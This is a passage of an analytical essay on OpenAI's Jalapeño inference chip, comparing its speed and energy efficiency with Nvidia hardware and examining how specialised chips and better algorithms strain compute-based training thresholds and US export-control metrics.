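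The speedup for one user is larger, and newer memory explains part of it. Jalapeño reads 15.4 TB a second, compared with 8 TB for a GB300. If we treat that factor of 1.9 as the physical gain and divide the speedup by it, following Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method, the 4.1-fold speedup on DeepSeek R1 leaves a factor of 2.1 for better design. The same calculation gives 2.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 1.4 for GPT-OSS. The split is rough because the systems may have used different numbers of chips.

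The design gain probably comes from shorter delays. Each of the chip's 64 core slices has its own nearby share of the HBM, according to Tom's Hardware, and a dedicated network combines their results. Peak arithmetic speed does not contribute, because Jalapeño's peak of 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second is below the 15 quadrillion of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300.

SemiAnalysis considers Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison for Jalapeño, because it uses the same generation of memory and has begun to reach customers. It finds Jalapeño ahead of Rubin per megawatt and about level per dollar. Yet it also reports that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a GB200, while Jalapeño's figure is 1.9. The two ratios were probably measured at different speeds per user. At the GB200's top speed of 535 tokens a second, Jalapeño produced 54 times as many tokens per kilowatt,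 because the GB200 could serve very few users at that speed. A forecaster should therefore compare the chips at the speed users will actually get.

The evidence is also limited because OpenAI supplied all the numbers, although SemiAnalysis watched the runs in the laboratory and confirmed that scores on a mathematics test matched those on Nvidia's chips. The tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, and did not cover the long sessions of AI agents.

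Jalapeño's energy efficiency is roughly on the existing trend. Its gain of 1.5 to 1.7 times over Blackwell Ultra equals 1.2 to 1.5 years of progress if efficiency doubles every two years. Epoch AI dates Blackwell Ultra to August 2025, and OpenAI plans to start using Jalapeño by the end of 2026, 16 months later. SemiAnalysis expects most of the production near the end of 2027, by which time the trend implies a larger gain. Jalapeño's speed for one user is further ahead, but Groq's and Cerebras's chips had already shown that such speeds were possible.

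Jalapeño also does little to change a forecast of training. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't design the chip for training and still depends on Nvidia. Cheaper token generation could free some GPUs for training and would help with reinforcement learning.

The speed of the chip's development is a better reason to expect a steeper trend. OpenAI says AI helped it go from the initial design to tape-out in nine months, while SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months from the hiring of the team. AI also cut the area of the matrix circuits by 10%, and a revised version of the chip should do about 25% more work per watt. If each generation doubled efficiency and a new one arrived every 16 months instead of every 24, annual efficiency growth would rise from 41% to 68%. Factories would still need time to produce the chips. A first generation also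 can't show whether later ones will bring equal gains, so OpenAI's second and third generations will be a much better test.

### Rules that count operations

Governments use operation counts in two kinds of rule, which specialised hardware affects differently. Training thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model, while export limits apply to the number of operations a chip can perform each second.

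The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Faster chips don't change how many operations it takes to train a given model, but they let more developers reach these thresholds. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, while the same number of chips ten times as fast would need about 29 days.

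Some hardware makes the operation count ambiguous. If a chip skips 70% of a network's operations during training, it performs only 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a run of 10²⁶ nominal operations. In an analogue or optical device, a physical process replaces the separate operations. Regulators could count the operations that an equivalent digital computer would need, but they would have to specify this in the rule.

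Better algorithms are a more immediate problem for these thresholds. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家 reports that since June Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, that progress would cancel the tenfold reduction in about 15 months. McCandlish also wants rules to account for what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

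backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a related worry about international agreements. Some proposals rely on monitoring every computer cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, and better algorithms bring smaller, unmonitored clusters within reach. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the strongest ones may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

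Export limits are harder to apply to specialised chips. The US rule of October 2023 measures chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence to be exported to China. An H100 scores about 15,800.

This measure leaves out memory and communication delays, which usually decide how fast a model generates text. Jalapeño scores about 53,600 and Blackwell Ultra 60,000, although Jalapeño is up to four times as fast for one user. Taalas's HC1, a more extreme case, performs about 270 trillion operations a second when it generates 16,960 tokens a second, which gives it a score of roughly 1,100 at 4 bits. Its rated peak could be higher, but a chip can run one model very fast and still score below the limit. For an analogue chip, the number of bits to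 multiply by isn't well defined.

The US has partly addressed this by adding memory to its export rules. It restricted exports of HBM in December 2024. In January 2026 it eased licence reviews for exports to China of chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6.5 TB/s of DRAM bandwidth. A chip that keeps its weights in SRAM may need little or no DRAM bandwidth, so the DRAM limit could fail to cover the feature that makes it fast.

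Limits on manufacturing technology have a similar gap. *Defying Moore* models a specialised chip on a 12-nanometre process and finds that it could outperform Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use newer processes. Nobody has shown this with a finished chip, and those GPUs are now several years old. But if smaller transistors give only a 2.9-fold gain, a country without access to them could make up much of the difference through better design.

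Regulators could instead measure speed and energy use on a few reference models, which would cover SRAM and analogue chips as well as GPUs. They would have to update the models regularly and test real hardware. A chip like the HC1 could run at most one of the reference models.
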